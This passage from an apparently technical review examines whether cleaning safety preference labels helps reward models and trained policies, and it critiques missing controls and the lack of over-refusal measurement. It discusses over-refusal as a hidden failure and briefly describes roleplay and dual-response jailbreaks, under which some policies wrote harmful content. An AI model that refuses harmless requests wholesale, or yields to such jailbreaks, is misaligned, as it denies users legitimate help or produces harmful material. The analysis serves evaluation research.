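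The gains measure recovery from errors that the researchers added. In the SelectiveRM paper's main reward model tests, they flipped 20% of labels in each direction, whereas Cleanlab had flagged only 1.4% of the original labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. SelectiveRM's R² rose from 0.772 at 20% noise to 0.791 at 5%, but the paper reports no policies trained at the lower noise rates, so we do not know how much correction would help with the dataset's original errors.

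Both papers lack two other comparisons. A policy trained with a clean-label reward model would show how much of the damage each method repaired. Scores for the policies before reinforcement learning would show whether the uncorrected reward model made them less safe or only improved their safety less.

Pan and colleagues also kept the training runs short, at 20 updates, partly to avoid over-optimisation. This is sensible, but it gives the policy less opportunity to find responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Anyone planning a longer run should repeat the safety tests at several points during training.

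### Better judgement or more refusals

All three tests contain only harmful requests, and the judge's instructions count any firm refusal as safe. A policy that answered every message with "I can't help with that" would score 100%. Neither paper tests the policies on harmless requests or measures their helpfulness, so a higher score could mean either that a policy recognises more jailbreaks or that it refuses more requests of every kind.

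The training signal may not prevent over-refusal. Pan and colleagues trained the reward models on severity ratings, and a refusal gets the same rating as a helpful answer that does no harm, so the ratings don't train the models to score the helpful answer higher. The penalty for drifting from the starting policy offers some protection, but they set its weight to only 0.001.

The papers' examples show real improvements on harmful prompts. In one, a jailbreak tells the model to play an amoral character and write a message persuading a teenager to try drugs. The CleanRM policy refuses, while the policies trained with the other five reward models write the message. In another, the prompt asks for a normal reply followed by one from a character with no restrictions. Several policies refuse in the first part and then explain in the second how to trick a company into shipping material for a bomb.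 The SelectiveRM policy simply refuses. These refusals are clearly appropriate, but a policy that refused every prompt would also produce them.

A simple model can estimate how much over-refusal could occur that the safety scores don't measure. Suppose the policy refuses any request it rates above some threshold of danger, and its ratings of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width. If CleanRM raised safe responses on HarmBench from 66.5% to 79.4% only by lowering this threshold, a 10% refusal rate on harmless requests would rise to about 19%. If it did so only by improving the policy's ability to recognise harm, that rate could stay at 10%. XSTest's 250 harmless questions would be enough to distinguish these two cases.

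Studies of relabelling that do include harmless requests show that both outcomes are possible. RuleAdapter's labels seemed to shift reward models towards refusal in general. Models trained on Lyu and Rahmani's rule-based labels refused fewer harmless prompts than models trained on a direct judge's labels, and about as many toxic ones. Their experiment compares two ways of labelling rather than cleaned and uncleaned data, but it measures refusals of both harmless and toxic prompts, as a test of cleaning should. PrefCleanBench, the largest comparison of cleaning methods, measures neither harmful answers nor over-refusal.

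### The missing control for PiKacHHU

Kumar and colleagues tested safety and over-refusal in policies trained on PiKacHHU, the dataset they filtered with GPT-4o-mini. Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, the harmful response rate was 23.5% with ordinary DPO and 9.9% with their method, which presents easier pairs first and updates the reference model between stages. Both methods used the same cleaned pairs, so the difference shows the effect of the training method, not of cleaning.

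The comparison with the starting models doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning either, because the paper includes no DPO run on the unfiltered pairs. Kumar and colleagues started from versions of the models with their safeguards removed. These gave harmful responses to about 85% of prompts on average, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned pairs reduced this to 23.5%. The unfiltered pairs would probably have helped less, since most of those from PKU-SafeRLHF contain two harmful responses.

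After ordinary DPO, the three models refused between 0% and 1.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, and with the new method between 0% and 1.1%. PiKacHHU contains only safe-versus-unsafe pairs, and these low rates show that training on such pairs doesn't have to cause over-refusal, at least in models that start with almost no tendency to refuse. The over-refusal tests did not cover models with their safety training intact, which might respond differently.

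In an additional experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained two of the models on 45,175 pairs built from BeaverTails, about four times as many as in PiKacHHU, and suggest that these pairs are noisier. After ordinary DPO, the harmful response rate was much higher than with PiKacHHU. Because the datasets also differ in size, this experiment may not supply the missing comparison.

| Training data for ordinary DPO | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
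|---|---|---|
| PiKacHHU | 22% | 38% |
| BeaverTails pairs | 72% | 59% |

But the datasets differ in more than label quality. The BeaverTails pairs cover only 4,617 prompts, about ten pairs each, and their safety labels come from people rather than GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini also judged the policies' answers, which favours the dataset it had filtered.

The label error rate estimated earlier is also too low to explain how badly the models learned the BeaverTails pairs. The trained policies gave the safe response a higher probability in only 61% to 63% of test pairs, compared with 86% to 89% for PiKacHHU. If 10% of the safety labels were wrong and half the responses were safe, about 81% of the pairs would be in the right order, 1% would be reversed and 18% would contain two safe or two unsafe responses. A model that judged safety perfectly and guessed on the last group would still match about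 90% of the labels. Most of the difference must have another cause, such as how similar the two responses in each pair are.

A proper test would train the same model in the same way on three datasets: all 92,840 original pairs, the 10,931 pairs in PiKacHHU, and a random 10,931 of the original pairs. Comparing PiKacHHU with the random sample would separate the effect of the filter from the effect of having less data. The test would need to repeat the training several times on each dataset and evaluate each policy on both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.
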